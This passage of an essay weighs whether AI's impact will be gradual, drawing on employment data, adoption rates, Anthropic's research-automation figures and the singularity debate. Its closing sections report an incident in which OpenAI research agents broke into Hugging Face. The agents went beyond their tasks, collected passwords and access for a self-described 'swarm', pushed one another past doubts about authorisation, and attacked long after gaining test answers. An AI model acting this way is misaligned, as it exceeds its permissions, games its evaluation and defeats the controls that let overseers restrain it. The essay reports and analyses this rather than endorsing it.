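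Other findings fit the AI explanation less well. The gap shrinks when the team allows for differences in education between occupations, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the details of the method. The Stanford institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early given that ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

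If AI did cause some of the gap, persuasion was not an early warning of it, because the team first reported the gap in August 2025, two months before the first contest between AI and expert persuaders.

### Whether slow adoption limits the impact

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which divides the path from ability to impact into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can be extremely slow. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

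They think AI is important, and they compare it to electricity. But they claim its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep improving fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. By this reasoning, AI's victory over champion debaters is almost no evidence of when disruption will come. The weakness of the thesis is that no test of AI's abilities could count against it. It can be tested only by how fast people adopt AI and what happens when they do.

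Early use of AI at work was modest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, fewer than one in five reported at the end of 2025 that they had recently used AI.

Narayanan's favourite example is less convincing. As O'Reilly quotes him, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using reasoning models on a given day, long after those models had come out. Use of reasoning rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switches to longer reasoning when needed. Much of the delay had come from a menu that people didn't bother with, and a single product update removed the need to use it.

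Automating a whole job is a high bar for disruption, because AI can put people out of work without meeting it. If a firm needs seven people where it used to need ten, three people are left looking for work, even though AI has not automated anyone's job from beginning to end. Some people nonetheless take the survival of whole jobs as evidence that impact is slow. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do a single job from 2022 from beginning to end, "not even translator or customer support associate".

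Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments don't refute this, since changing one's mind about a policy is not against one's interests. The donation experiment comes closer to refuting it, because participants gave up real money, though someone who gives to a children's charity may well be doing what they want.

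The experiments do weaken the reasoning behind the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few tasks like chess, in which computing power lets a machine far outperform people, and they did not expect persuasion to be one. But much of AI's lead over the debaters came from speed, as in chess.

### Systems that don't wait for anyone to adopt them

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This is a good point about adoption but a weaker one about impact, since the GitHub developers also adopted AI quickly and released only somewhat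 more software.

The stronger argument is that slow adoption by most people hardly matters if AI companies adopt AI quickly. These companies have few regulations to satisfy and know the technology better than anyone. If they use AI to build better AI, its abilities could grow very fast while hospitals are still deciding whether to use it, and the resulting systems might then help remove the other obstacles.

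Anthropic's figures support the first half of this. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, which the company suspects is also too high.

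Human review has become a bottleneck even at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. Demirer and colleagues found much the same elsewhere. Anthropic has started to automate part of the review. In a retrospective check, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

The most important question for the argument is whether AI can also take over deciding what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred those from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But Anthropic had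 picked these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

In another project, Claude agents spent 800 hours in total on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. AI is evidently speeding up research that has a clear measure of success, but its ability to decide which research is worth doing is much less certain.

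Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even AI that improves itself would run into limits outside the laboratory. Anthropic partly agrees, and points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the AI. So both sides could be right for a while, with AI improving quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changes slowly.

The July break-in is a harder case for them. They write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. An AI persuader needs someone to listen and a coding tool needs someone to use its code, but an intruder needs nobody's cooperation, so slow adoption offers little protection against harms of this kind.

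Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the model by running it with tools and weakened safeguards on a network with a route to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails on its public products would have detected what the agents were doing. If so, ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack, and it is harder to say whether the same guardrails would detect the next one.

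### The claim that the singularity had arrived

A few days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The word usually means the point when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Elon Musk made the same claim on X, replying to a post that included the break-in among recent advances. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, suggested that the break-in made it easy to see why Altman might have a point, although Altman's quoted remarks don't mention it.

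This is the same argument as the ones from chess and persuasion, applied to a different skill. Few people can break into a well-defended computer system, so a machine that does it seems to have reached a more general level of ability. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group replied that escaping from a test environment would be only one part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, which he said "didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who had studied the attack and similarly concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

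OpenAI's fuller account, published a month later, suggests Jackson's reply was a little too simple. Most of the attack did grow out of an assigned task, because agents stuck on a security test went looking for the answers. But some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, which they called a "swarm", although nobody had given them that goal. Agents also picked up goals from one another, and when one hesitated over whether an action was authorised, another sent it a message telling it to go ahead.

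The same account makes the agents look less like a superior intelligence. They got in one another's way, and many misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers they needed and gained nothing from it.

The break-in is better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory was, since the agents had to find unfamiliar flaws, write software and coordinate over several days. But it took place entirely on computers, where a program can try something thousands of times and see immediately whether it worked. The break-in is therefore a much stronger reason to expect more from AI in programming and security than to expect AI to run a hospital.

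Altman's version of the claim is also very hard to test. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he argued that the change would come gradually, with each new ability soon seeming routine. If daily life can carry on as normal during a singularity, we can't tell from either an ordinary week or a dramatic one whether it has begun. OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion from the incident, which the evidence supports whether or not a singularity is under way. It called the incident a "warning shot" that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed.
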